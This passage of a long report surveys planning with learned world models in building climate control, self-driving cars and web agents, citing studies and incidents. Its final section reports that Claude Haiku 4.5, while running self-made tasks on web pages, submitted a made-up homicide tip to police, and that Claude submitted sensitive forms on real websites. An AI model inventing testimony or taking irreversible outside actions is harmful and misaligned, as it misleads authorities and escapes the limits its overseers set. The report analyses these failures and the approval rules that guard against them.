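| Studying the system, collecting data, adding sensors | 70 | 29% |
| Installing, testing and maintaining the planner | 60 | 25% |
| Writing the control software | 30 | 13% |

Modelling was the largest item, but it took a third of the time rather than 70%. Counting all the data work as modelling raises the share to 62%, so the figures may differ partly because they define modelling differently. The team also had a ready-made software library that reduced the modelling work. This evidence comes from only one building, but it suggests that a team given a perfect model would still have most of the work to do.

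Commercial viability depends on how much of the engineering must be repeated for each building. Khabbazi and colleagues cite a residential project that took 190 engineer-days, 40 of which would be needed again for every new house. If a household spends $2,000 a year on heating and cooling, a 16% saving is worth $320 a year. At $500 a day, 40 days of engineering would cost $20,000, which would take more than 60 years to recover. A campus with a large enough energy bill could recover the same cost within months.

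### A new model for each building

Two offices of the same size can differ in insulation, equipment, sensors and occupants' habits, so the constants fitted in one are wrong for the other. The offices' ordinary records also have the same weakness as Google's. De Coninck and colleagues found that a model of a single house did worse in one of two experiments, probably because its training data contained too little information.

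Hu and colleagues therefore deliberately varied the airflow on one floor of a Berkeley office building. They set it to maximum in one zone and to minimum in the neighbouring zones, then moved on to another zone every two hours. They did this on weekends because the rooms could become uncomfortable and because people give off heat. That heat was the main difficulty on working days. It raised room temperatures by up to about 1 °C, varied from week to week, and was one reason predictions got worse the further ahead they went. Continually re-estimating it from the latest temperatures improved the predictions significantly.

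Google could finish exploring in three hours partly because a server floor responds to changes in cooling within minutes and has hardly any people in it. The floor's regular layout also let Google use one set of model weights for many cooling units, which would not work in an office with spaces as different as a lift shaft, a library and sunny corner rooms.

Researchers are now trying to train one model for many buildings. *Very Exciting* (2026) tested a neural network trained on data from other buildings, where the heating was deliberately ramped up and down. With no data from the new building, the network gave the lowest cost in 25 of 32 simulated cases, and a linear model that learned while running did best in the other 7. *Neural Parameter Estimation of RC Thermal Building Models for Model Predictive Control* (2026) keeps the grey-box equations and trains a network to estimate their constants,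 an approach that worked best in 6 of 8 simulated buildings. If these results hold in real buildings, they would remove much of the modelling work, but engineers would still spend weeks connecting sensors and old control systems.

Model-free learning doesn't avoid the problem either. Pritoni and colleagues point out that it needs an accurate simulator or a large set of records to train on, and that preparing these often takes about as much work as building a model for planning.

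### When the plant changes

A fitted model also goes out of date. *Model Life Extension for Continuous Process* (Kono and Koizumi, 2023) describes refineries and chemical plants that run around the clock while their equipment wears and their raw materials change. Operators may keep the same targets for months, so the records contain little information about how the plant now responds. Engineers usually refit the model after a *step test*, in which they suddenly change the inputs while operators watch the disturbed plant. Kono and Koizumi propose using data from the few occasions when operators change a target anyway. In a simulated distillation column, these data could correct the model without a step test.

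Some drift between a model and the real building is harmless. In *Humidity-Aware Model Predictive Control for Residential Air Conditioning* (2024), researchers found after 24 days that their model of a house missed the peaks in electricity use. The planner still saved energy because it mainly needed to predict the next temperature and the general course of the load. The error would have mattered if the household had paid a charge based on its highest peak.

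The Berkeley program refits the constants for the walls and fans every day, which handles gradual change but did not handle broken compressors. In March 2025, one of the four rooftop cooling units had no working compressor and another had only half its capacity, but the planner kept making plans that relied on them. Pritoni and colleagues call its response to the failure automatic, but according to Zanetti and colleagues' more detailed account, people noticed the fault and changed the limits on cooling power to 0% and 50%. With the correct limits, the planner found a good solution by itself, which was to blow cold outside air through the building all night before a warm day.

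During a wildfire, staff closed the outside air dampers to keep out smoke, and the planner malfunctioned because its model still included a supply of fresh air. The team had to write a wildfire mode, an example of the dependence on specialists that Pritoni and colleagues call the "PhD-in-the-loop".

Zanetti and colleagues suggest that AI agents could take over some of the specialists' work, such as matching sensor names to equipment, assembling models from templates and watching for faults. They also warn that an agent could produce a plausible but wrong setting and damage equipment, and that a second agent checking the first might make the same mistakes.

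## Self-driving cars among people who react

Unlike the server load and water temperature that affect a data centre's cooling, other drivers respond to what a self-driving car does. Their responses are much harder to predict than the car's own motion. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² from 20 m/s stops after about 33 m, and engineers can confirm this repeatedly on a test track. But they can't use the laws of physics to calculate the chance that a driver in the next lane will slow down to let the car in.

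### Predicting first and planning second

Most methods work in two stages. A prediction model forecasts where each nearby car and pedestrian will go, based only on what everyone has done so far. The planner then treats these forecasts as fixed and looks for a path around them. *Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) explains that this makes a car overly cautious, because it ignores the car's influence on other people. Suppose a car on a slip road needs a gap of 35 m and the traffic is moving with gaps of 25 m. The predicted gaps stay at 25 m, so the car waits at the end of the slip road, even though a driver might drop back as soon as the car began to edge over. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem.

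*INTERACT* (2026) observes that prediction models have become very accurate but that their benefit for planning among reacting drivers "remains marginal". One reason it gives is that most of these models ignore what the self-driving car intends to do.

A model could instead predict everyone's movements jointly, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of road users. *M2I* (2022) calls the problem unmanageable even for two cars with a few hundred possible destinations each. With 300 destinations per car, two cars have 90,000 combinations and three have 27 million. Forecasting each car separately and discarding the combinations in which cars collide takes less computation. But this method misses subtler reactions, such as a driver slowing during a left turn to keep a safe distance from a car that would not have hit them.

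Another approach is to give the prediction model the self-driving car's plan. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) frames the planner's question as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" The developers train the model on recorded traffic, with one car's actual future path as an extra input. The planner can then enter each of its candidate paths and compare the predicted reactions. These predictions can be far too optimistic, because the recorded drivers had reasons for their actions that may not apply to the planner's candidate paths.

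### Why recorded merges mislead

Suppose a company has recorded 1,000 situations in which a driver could have merged in front of another car. Drivers merged in 100 of them, when the other car was already making room, and the other car yielded in 95% of those cases. In the other 900, drivers stayed in their lane. If they had tried to merge, the other car would have yielded in 30% of those cases.

A model fitted to the merges predicts that the other car yields 95% of the time. To decide whether to merge in any of the 1,000 situations, regardless of what the other car is doing, the planner needs a different probability. Causal theory writes it with the word "do", to mark an action that someone imposes rather than observes:

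$$P(\text{yield} \mid \text{do(merge)}) = 0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.30 = 0.365.$$

A planner that trusted the 95% and merged every time would expect 50 refusals and get 635.

Statisticians call this *confounding*: whether the other car was making room affected both the driver's decision and the result. Recording ten times as many merges would produce the same 95%. Giving the model data on whether the other car is making room would help, since it could then limit the 95% to those situations. But the recordings contain no merges from the other 900, so any prediction there is a guess. A car company can't fill such gaps by having its cars merge at random, the way Google could move its fans and valves at random.

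### When the plan gives away the answer

Tang and colleagues identified a related problem in models that receive the car's whole future path. In a recording, a driver who speeds up through a junction has often done so because the other car has already slowed. The model can therefore learn to treat acceleration as a sign that the other car is yielding. That inference fails when a planner gives the model a path that the car has not yet driven, because the other car has not slowed down yet.

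They demonstrated this with two simulated cars, each 15 m from the point where their paths crossed. The human-driven car was travelling at 8 m/s and the robot car at 5 m/s. The simulated drivers normally gave way to whichever car would arrive first, here the human-driven one, and their speeds also varied at random. The robot car planned to accelerate hard, to 10 m/s. Predictions based on past cases in which a car accelerated like this had the human-driven car always yielding and the two never colliding. When the robot car carried out the plan, the other car sometimes did not yield. When it did yield, it started braking much later than predicted.

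Tang and colleagues then tested Trajectron++, a published prediction model, on recordings of real traffic. They gave it six seconds of the car's future path and measured how much each two-second part improved its predictions of what other people would do in the first two seconds. The car's later actions cannot influence what people do in those first two seconds, yet the last four seconds of its path accounted for roughly 40% of the improvement. When the researchers blocked the connection that leaked information about the later path, its contribution fell to almost nothing.

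Ordinary accuracy tests give higher scores to models with the leak. On one standard score, the original Trajectron++ improved by 13.4% when it received the car's path, but the corrected version improved by only 4.8%. *MotionLM* (2023) reports a similar pattern for another model, which improved on one score by 8.2% when the car's whole future was revealed and by 3.7% when it was revealed step by step. The paper notes that the step-by-step version is the one that matters for judging whether a plan is safe.

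*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) measured how often such predictions lead to crashes, which Tang and colleagues did not. It compared several planners in merges from a slip road, where the approaching car might not yield. Three planners that used predictions conditioned on their own plans collided in 15% to 25% of their 20 runs each, because the predictions were too optimistic. The paper's own method detected when the other car was not going to yield, and waited.

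Still, *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) found that planning worked better when predictions took the car's plan into account than when they ignored it in the same test scenes. The results are compatible because a plan can help predict reactions as long as its later parts don't affect predictions about earlier moments.

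When a single model predicts both the car's actions and other drivers' reactions, a search for good outcomes can end up choosing the reactions as well as the actions. Several methods keep the two separate. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains one model of the car's policy and another of how the world responds. Tang and colleagues recommend building the model so that people can react only to what the car has already done, and adding a detector for plans unlike any in the training data.

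*Driving is a Game* (2025) uses game theory instead. Its planner repeatedly works out each driver's best action, assuming that the others keep to their current plans. The resulting plan accounts for other people's reactions, and the paper reports large gains on interactive driving benchmarks, but the method requires assumptions about what each driver wants.

None of these methods can supply the missing 900 merges. To learn what happens in those situations, someone has to try merging.

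### Thirteen futures for each situation

In a simulator, researchers can try the actions that drivers avoided. *BranchDrive* (Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon, 2026) used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to create 606 situations with 13 possible futures each. An expert program drives in one future. In the other twelve, the car accelerates, brakes, steers left or steers right at one of three strengths for 2.5 seconds, and then the expert takes over again.

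A model that received both the recent history and the chosen action predicted the car's path with an average error of 2.2 m. The error was 4.2 m with the history alone and 4.9 m with the action alone. Using the predictions from both inputs to choose among the 13 actions reduced the average shortfall from the best action by 44%, compared with a fixed choice based on the training data.

The model was not accurate enough for cautious planning. Khanzada and colleagues added a safety check that allowed for errors in the predicted distance to other road users. Such pessimism protects a planner from choosing overrated plans, but here the check rejected every alternative to the expert's driving.

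### SAFER: learning from staged crashes

In the merging example, a planner can rely on its model when the other car is making room, but there it does no better than the human drivers. To improve on them, it would have to find the 270 other situations in which the other car would have yielded, and it could meet 630 refusals while searching. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a dilemma between exploiting what the model has learned and exploring beyond it, because exploring on a road can cause a crash.

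SAFER gets its examples of crashes by letting other driving programs crash in simulation. Its training data cover about 610 hours of driving in CARLA, split into about 22 million steps of a tenth of a second each. An expert program drove just under half of this normally. Most of the rest came from 13 partly trained versions of a driving program, with random disturbances added. In the remainder, the expert drove with disturbances and deliberate mistakes, such as braking late, but only when it could still have stopped in time. The data include more than 30,000 collisions. For every step, including those where another program was driving, they also include the action the expert would have taken and its estimate of how good the situation was.

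SAFER learns a world model from these data and plans with it by model-predictive control. Every tenth of a second, it compares 270 sequences of steering, braking and acceleration, looking 1.6 seconds ahead. Each sequence $a$ gets the score

$$J(a) = \sum_{k=0}^{15} \gamma^k S_k\,\hat r_k + \gamma^{16} S_{16}\,\bar V - 50\,\bar\rho(a).$$

Here $\hat r_k$ is the predicted reward at each step, $S_k$ is the predicted chance that the drive has not yet ended, and $\bar V$ is the estimated value of the final state. The last term penalizes danger, where $\bar\rho$ is the predicted probability that a collision has already happened, averaged over the 16 steps. The penalty is 50 points for a collision predicted with certainty in the first step and 12.5 points for one in the thirteenth.

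Recorded driving data is also confounded. Drivers brake hard when they are in danger, so a network trained on this data can learn that braking makes a collision more likely. To counter this, Qu and colleagues penalise the network during training whenever it predicts more risk for the same actions with harder braking.

After the initial training, SAFER drove for another million steps, about 28 hours, and learned from the results. The data contained relatively few collisions with pedestrians, so the team added 6.5 million steps, many with pedestrians stepping into the road, and trained the system again. They tested each version on 76 routes through dense simulated traffic, driving each route three times. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.6 for hitting a vehicle.

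| Version | Driving score | Routes completed without a collision | Pedestrians hit per 100 km | Vehicles hit per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the expert, no planning | 0.65 | 38.6% | 19.5 | 27.9 |
| Planning without the collision penalty | 0.62 | 38.2% | 20.6 | 31.7 |
| Planning with the collision penalty | 0.70 | 50.4% | 12.7 | 28.3 |
| After learning from its own driving | 0.77 | 57.5% | 8.8 | 20.6 |
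| After retraining with more pedestrian data | 0.80 | 61.8% | 5.5 | 16.0 |

Planning by itself did not significantly change the score. The car got stuck less often but ran more than four times as many red lights. The collision penalty and the practice both brought significant gains. Retraining significantly reduced the offences, but the car also got stuck more often, so the score's rise from 0.77 to 0.80 was not significant.

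SAFER is based on SimDist, the method that helped a robot dog cross a slippery slope by retraining only the network that predicts the next states. When Qu and colleagues retrained only that network for driving, the score rose from 0.70 to 0.72, which was not significant, and pedestrian collisions did not fall. They also had to retrain SAFER's estimates of reward and risk. Even then, practice did not raise the score in the two towns where the system had never driven during training.

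The results leave open whether a car should plan as it drives. DreamerV3, which uses a world model to train a policy in advance, scored 0.82 after training on the same data, without the expert's labels or the extra practice. The difference from SAFER's 0.80 was not significant, but DreamerV3 hit only 1.1 pedestrians per 100 km. On a second benchmark, which replays 100 traffic situations recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo, SAFER earned more reward than any other method tested. But it crashed in 18.6% of the ordinary situations and 31.4% of those with an added car that tried to cause a collision, while the lowest crash rates among the other methods were 15.1% and 25.1%.

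SAFER's risk network also failed to predict most of the system's own crashes. When Qu and colleagues replayed collisions from the training data, the network gave at least 95% of them a probability above 0.5 one second before impact, with no false alarms in 4,500 checks of safe driving. But the final system had 68 collisions while moving in the CARLA tests, and the predicted probability passed 0.5 in the last 1.6 seconds for only about 4% of those with vehicles and 5% of those with pedestrians. Much of the difference is probably because the planner avoids plans that the network rates as dangerous, so the collisions that remain are mostly ones the network misses.

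The final version still hit something about every 4.5 km. The simulator also gave it a perfect overhead view, which no real car has. Qu and colleagues suggest that a test track with a safety driver could provide similar training data for real cars, because the method needs only a driver who can make recoverable mistakes and an expert to judge them.

### Testing in simulation

The simplest simulated test replays a recorded drive with new software in control of the car, while everyone else follows their original path. If the software brakes earlier than the original driver, a recorded car may hit it from behind, because recorded cars can't react. SAFER's second benchmark has this flaw, so for that benchmark Qu and colleagues stopped training the system to associate braking with lower risk.

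To make the other cars in a simulation react, developers need a model of how people drive, and that model can have the same bias as the planner's. If simulated drivers yield to 95% of merges and real drivers yield to 36.5%, an overconfident planner will pass the simulated test but fail on the road.

Waymo (2026) says its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, and billions more in simulation. The Waymo World Model builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind that learned from a large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and lidar data, the distance measurements its cars make with lasers. The model lets Waymo simulate things its fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

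Waymo's engineers can change a simulation by altering the car's driving, rearranging the road and its users, or describing a new time of day, weather or scene in words. For example, they can return to a drive in which the car yielded and test whether it could safely have been more assertive. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

Waymo's announcement gives many examples but no figures comparing simulated results with results on the road. The company's mileage is evidence about the finished cars, but it does not show how accurate the simulator is or how much it contributed.

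Tests of two public driving models suggest that "what if" questions need particular care. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) simulated drives in which, for example, a car came out of a side street. They then had each model predict what the camera would have shown if the self-driving car had accelerated or braked instead. The correct prediction still includes the car from the side street, which the team could check by rerunning the simulation with the new action.

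The team scored the models on a scale from 0, where the event is missing, to 1, where it appears correctly. Vista scored 0.33 to 0.38 and DrivingWorld 0.24 to 0.31, depending on the similarity measure. Their videos looked smooth but were closer to a version of the scene without the event. The models received only the first part of the recording, which gave no sign that a car was about to appear.

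When Zhang and colleagues transferred the original camera's later recordings into the new view, the scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70. They did not test Waymo's model, and their questions covered only one second, during which the other road users did not react. A simulation of a merge also has to predict how the other driver responds to the change.

Developers need simulation most for rare failures, but these are also the hardest to check against real driving. Suppose a car fails in some way once every 10 million miles. In 200 million miles, the company would record about 20 failures, too few to detect that a simulator's failure rate was wrong by a third. The software also changes during those miles, which leaves even fewer failures for any one version.

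### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected as many as 130,000 customers and that videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

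A backlog like this can grow quickly. If a company can answer 10 requests a minute but 15 arrive, 300 are waiting after an hour, and a new request takes half an hour to reach the front. A simulation of one car at one dark junction would not reveal the problem, because the delay depends on how many other cars are sending requests at the same time. In its account, Waymo attributes the delays to this backlog and does not mention an error in a planning model.

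Waymo paused the service while city officials were urging people to stay off the roads. It told the cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in groups. It has since begun sending the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that the cars can cross dark junctions "more decisively", and it is revising the confirmation procedure. It also promised to update its emergency plans and its training for first responders. Fewer confirmation requests should mean a smaller backlog, but the cars will then rely more on their own software at junctions where they would previously have requested confirmation.

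Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Much of that proof would have to come from simulation, and the simulator would need to predict how thousands of frightened people drive when the lights are out and some roads are blocked.

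## Software agents on live websites

Unlike a road, a website runs on rules that programmers wrote, which decide what happens after each click. An agent that shops or books travel for someone can't use those rules to search ahead, as a program can in Go, because they run on a company's server. The agent receives only the pages that the server sends back.

### Why a website resists search

Most of a website's state is in databases that visitors never see. Suppose an agent clicks "Place order" and the browser reports that the connection timed out. The server may have recorded the order before the connection failed, or it may never have received it, and the error message is the same either way. If the order has gone through in 30% of such failures, clicking again will create a duplicate 30% of the time, and giving up will leave the customer without an order 70% of the time. Opening the order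 history first carries no risk and usually shows whether the order went through, but a planner will do that only if its model allows for both possibilities.

The rules also change without notice. A company can redesign its checkout overnight, or show visitors one of two versions of a page to see which sells more. Other people are using the site at the same time, so someone else may buy the last seat on a flight while the agent is filling in the passenger's name.

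Many actions are also hard or impossible to undo. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the examples of submitting an order, creating an account and changing privacy settings, all on a single shopping site. AlphaZero could return to the same position 800 times to choose one move, but a browser's back button only brings back the earlier page. It doesn't take a lamp out of the basket or unsend an email.

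### Tree search in a copy

Researchers can reset a website at will if they run their own copy. The benchmark VisualWebArena includes working copies of a classified-ads site, a shop and a discussion forum. In 2024, Koh and colleagues built an agent that runs a tree search on these sites with real clicks. To return to an earlier page, it resets the whole site and repeats the clicks that led there. This method doesn't work on a live shop because nobody outside the company can reset the site.

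Gu and colleagues replaced the exploratory clicks with predictions. Their agent, WebDreamer, relies on the fact that a large language model has read a great deal about websites and can often tell what a button will do. It chooses each action in four steps:

1. **Propose.** A language model looks at a screenshot of the page and suggests several actions. It then reviews the list and drops the irrelevant ones.
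2. **Predict.** A language model writes a short description of what each remaining action would change.
3. **Score.** A language model rates each predicted result as completing the task (1), on track (0.5) or wrong (0). WebDreamer averages several ratings.
4. **Act.** The agent carries out the action with the highest score, looks at the real page and starts again.

This is model-predictive control with sentences in place of numbers. In one example, the agent considered clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" or typing "Disk" into a text box. It clicked "Electronics" because that action had the highest score, 0.8.

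The team compared WebDreamer with tree search and with a reactive agent, which picks an action from the current page without simulating or searching. The WebDreamer figures here are from tests using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Agent | VisualWebArena (copies) | Online-Mind2Web (live sites) | Mind2Web-Live (live sites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| WebDreamer | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
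| Tree search | 26.2% | Not feasible | Not feasible |

The two live tests of WebDreamer were small. It completed 11 more tasks than the reactive agent out of 100 in the first test, and 5 more out of 104 in the second. An automatic judge that agrees with people about 85% of the time scored the first test, so the true gain there could be noticeably larger or smaller.

WebDreamer performed nearly as well as tree search on the copied sites and was much faster. Depending on the site, a task took the reactive agent 68 to 88 seconds, WebDreamer 179 to 234 seconds, and tree search 749 to 972 seconds. Tree search made 10 to 14 moves per task, while the other two made about 3 to 5.

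The predictions themselves seem to matter. When Gu and colleagues removed them and had the language model score the proposed actions directly, the agent did only slightly better than the reactive one.

Dreamer-7B, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, was trained to make the same predictions. A program clicked, typed and selected options more or less at random on public web pages, and another model compared screenshots from before and after each action and described what had changed. After training on 3.1 million of these examples, Dreamer-7B was nearly as useful as GPT-4o on live sites, with success rates of 35% and 24% in two tests. Google similarly used a random walk to learn how its fans and valves affected a server floor. But a program exploring public pages this way will rarely pay for anything or send a message to a real person, so its data are probably least informative about the clicks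 that are hardest to undo.

### Why one step ahead worked best

WebDreamer can also predict two or three steps ahead. On the live sites of Online-Mind2Web, it beat the reactive agent at every horizon but did best when it predicted only one step ahead.

Gu and colleagues traced the decline to invented actions. To look two steps ahead, the language model has to predict the next page and then propose an action on it. It tended to propose whatever would help with the task, even if the predicted page offered no such option. Suppose the task is to find a disk drive and the candidate links are "Electronics" and "Help". After one step, the model compares a page of electronic goods with a page of customer-service articles, and the better choice is obvious. After two steps, it may have invented a link to disk drives on the help page. Both sequences then appear to be on track, so their scores no longer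 distinguish the good click from the bad one.

Errors also compound from page to page, but the robot arms that planned from video generally did better with longer rollouts despite compounding errors. One likely reason for the difference is that an arm can always move left or close its gripper, while the actions available on a website depend on the page. A planner that predicts the wrong page therefore also has the wrong actions to choose from.

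*World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes WAC, an agent that keeps the planning horizon at one step. When every candidate action looks bad, WebDreamer carries out the least bad one, whereas WAC gives the language model feedback on what was wrong and prompts it for new candidates. This raised the success rate by 1.8 percentage points on VisualWebArena and 1.3 on Online-Mind2Web. However, after a limited number of attempts, WAC carries out the best-scoring action even if it still looks bad. If that action is irreversible, stopping to ask the user would be safer.

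### Manuals for the model

In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured where language models' predictions fail. They tested two versions of Claude and one of Qwen on recordings from WebArena (a set of website copies) and OSWorld (a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs).

In the first test, the model saw a page and an action and had to choose between the real next page and a similar page from the same recording. The three models were right 77% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 84% to 87% of the time when telling a promising series of pages from an unproductive one. But when they had to write out the whole procedure for a task, only 50% to 65% of their plans agreed with the software's instructions. The plans read well but included steps that were in the wrong order or that the program didn't allow.

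When models could consult the relevant manual or tutorial, 85% to 95% of their plans agreed with the instructions. A model could score well by copying, because the reference procedures also came from tutorials. The test also had only 40 tasks, and a language model graded the plans.

A better test is whether the manuals help an agent finish its work. R-WoM, the team's own agent, retrieves the tutorials most relevant to its task and gives them to the model before the model makes predictions. It then ranks the predicted outcomes against one another, because scoring them separately often fails to distinguish between plausible plans. The results below are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

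| Agent | OSWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions, no manuals | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Manuals only | 27.8% | 32.8% |
| Predictions only (WebDreamer) | 31.2% | 31.9% |
| Both (R-WoM) | 38.5% | 34.6% |

On OSWorld, manuals alone didn't help and predictions alone helped little, but combining them added 10 points. One task was to copy a screenshot to the cursor's position in a document. The agent lost the cursor's position and got stuck when it had no tutorial, but with one it used the "Insert Image" command, which leaves the cursor where it is.

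Manuals also made it useful to look further ahead. In these tests, WebDreamer stopped improving beyond two steps ahead, while R-WoM improved up to about three. With a manual, the model can look up the next screen's options, which WebDreamer had been making up.

Mei and colleagues chose tasks for which tutorials existed, about a quarter of the tasks in OSWorld and a third of the task types in WebArena. For other tasks, they used a program to write tutorials from about 2,000 recorded sessions. The gain from these was smaller, from 45.8% to 49.3% with the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A tutorial can explain how to cancel a booking, but it can't reveal hidden state, such as whether the airline has already charged the card.

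### An exact simulator that most agents couldn't use

A perfect simulator should solve the problem if inaccurate predictions are the only cause. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents an exact copy of their environment. An agent could try an action in the copy at any time and see what would happen before deciding what to do for real.

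The tasks were two grid puzzles, finding the way through simulated rooms, and moving objects with a simulated robot arm. The team tested nine models that can process images, from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. These are the average success rates for six of them:

| Model | Without the simulator | With the simulator | Tasks in which it used the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
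| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | Nearly 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |

Only the two GPT-5 models improved on average, and gains of one or two points could be due to chance. GPT-5 gained most in the grid puzzles, rising from 77% to 89% in one and from 6% to 14% in the other. The other three models, including GPT-4o, did worse. When the team required agents to simulate before every action, average performance fell further.

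The agents had accurate information but used it badly. Some kept simulating and replanning without making progress, and agents that called the simulator more often tended to succeed less. They also tended to simulate only the action they already favoured. In one of the puzzles, the agent has to cross a grid without falling into a hole. A short conventional program could avoid every hole by using the exact copy to test each move and discarding the fatal ones. AlphaZero's search works because a fixed procedure decides what to simulate and how to combine the results, whereas Qian and colleagues left both decisions to the language model.

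The study shows that an accurate model isn't enough without a reliable way to use it. WebDreamer may have worked partly because it follows a fixed routine of comparing several candidates. But none of the study's tasks involved a website, and the team left out Claude and Gemini because of the cost, so the results don't show that a simulator of a shop would be useless to a current agent.

Stronger agents also have less to gain from predictions of the next page. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent on a smaller version of WebArena. A second model commented on each action the agent proposed, and the agent could then choose a different one.

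| What the second model provided | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.7% |
| A prediction of the next page | 73.1% |
| A forecast of the rest of the task | 71.1% |
| A forecast up to the next subgoal | 74.1% |
| Warnings of likely failures, after special training | 80.4% |

The first four results are too close to rank with confidence. Predicting the next page probably added so little because Claude could already work out what most clicks would do. The agent changed its plan mostly when the second model warned of a failure. But passing on only the warnings in the subgoal forecasts gave 72.9%, no better than giving the agent no help. The rise to 80.4% must therefore have come largely from the special training.

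For that training, Wang and colleagues had the agent attempt the same tasks repeatedly and compared its successes with its failures to find where it went wrong. They then trained the second model further alongside the agent. This works on a copy of a website, but on a live shop the agent might place a real order each time it fails.

### How the strongest agents work

On the original OSWorld tasks, the best agents now score higher than people. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, listed the leading system, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, at 90.2% and Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%. People score 72.4%, according to gentic.news.

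Agents still struggle with longer tasks. According to Epoch AI, the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and an agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, with an average of about 27 per task. The highest full-completion rate recorded by Steel.dev is 32.0%, for Muse Spark 1.3, although partial scores exceed 75%. AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7%, but Steel.dev notes that Anthropic, which makes Claude, changed some of the tasks and the grading for its run.

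Partial success is worth less on a live website than in a benchmark. An agent that books the flights for a trip but fails to find a hotel has passed half the benchmark's checkpoints, but its user may be worse off than with no booking.

These results don't appear to depend on planning with an explicit model. Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% as a general-purpose model with one attempt per task. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) also gives results for another benchmark, APEX-Agents, where Gemini 3.5 Flash came first with 49.6% and Claude Fable 5 second with 45.0%. The leading models there ran in a ReAct loop, in which a model reasons in words, acts, reads the result and reasons again. No separate program simulates several actions and compares their scores.

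The leaderboards don't describe every system in enough detail to rule out planning of this kind. An agent can also predict results as part of its reasoning, for example by noting that a button will probably submit the form. The theorem by Richens and colleagues suggests that an agent this capable must have learned a lot about how software behaves. But a prediction mixed in with the rest of an agent's reasoning is harder to check than WebDreamer's predictions, which a person could read before the agent clicked.

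### Asking before an irreversible action

An agent can recover from a wrong click on a menu by replanning, but it can't undo a payment that way. The usual safeguard is for the agent to ask its user before it does anything irreversible.

Letting an agent decide when to ask the user a question may reduce interruptions, but the agent can skip a necessary question if it underestimates the risk. Suppose it has found a non-refundable ticket for $400 and there is a 5% chance that the date is wrong. Buying without asking has an expected cost of $20, and a question takes the user half a minute, so the agent should ask. But if the agent's model estimates the chance of a mistake at 0.1%, the expected cost appears to be 40 cents and the agent buys the ticket without asking. A fixed rule, such as always asking before a payment, avoids this because it doesn't depend on the agent's estimate.

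A fixed rule still needs a list of the actions it covers, and these lists are incomplete. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One of the pages was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police.

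The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), they didn't prohibit submitting forms. The model sent a tip in which it wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police department's system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

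The message was a reasonable way to fill in the form, but its real effect depended on who would receive it, which a prediction of the next page would not have covered. WebDreamer's scoring also leaves this out because it measures progress on the task. If the task is to complete the form, a page that thanks the sender for the tip gets the highest score.

A more cautious rule would let the agent only read by default and require approval before it sends any information. The browser can enforce this by holding those requests until they are approved, whatever the agent predicts about them. A separate controller protected the electrical panel in the California house in a similar way.

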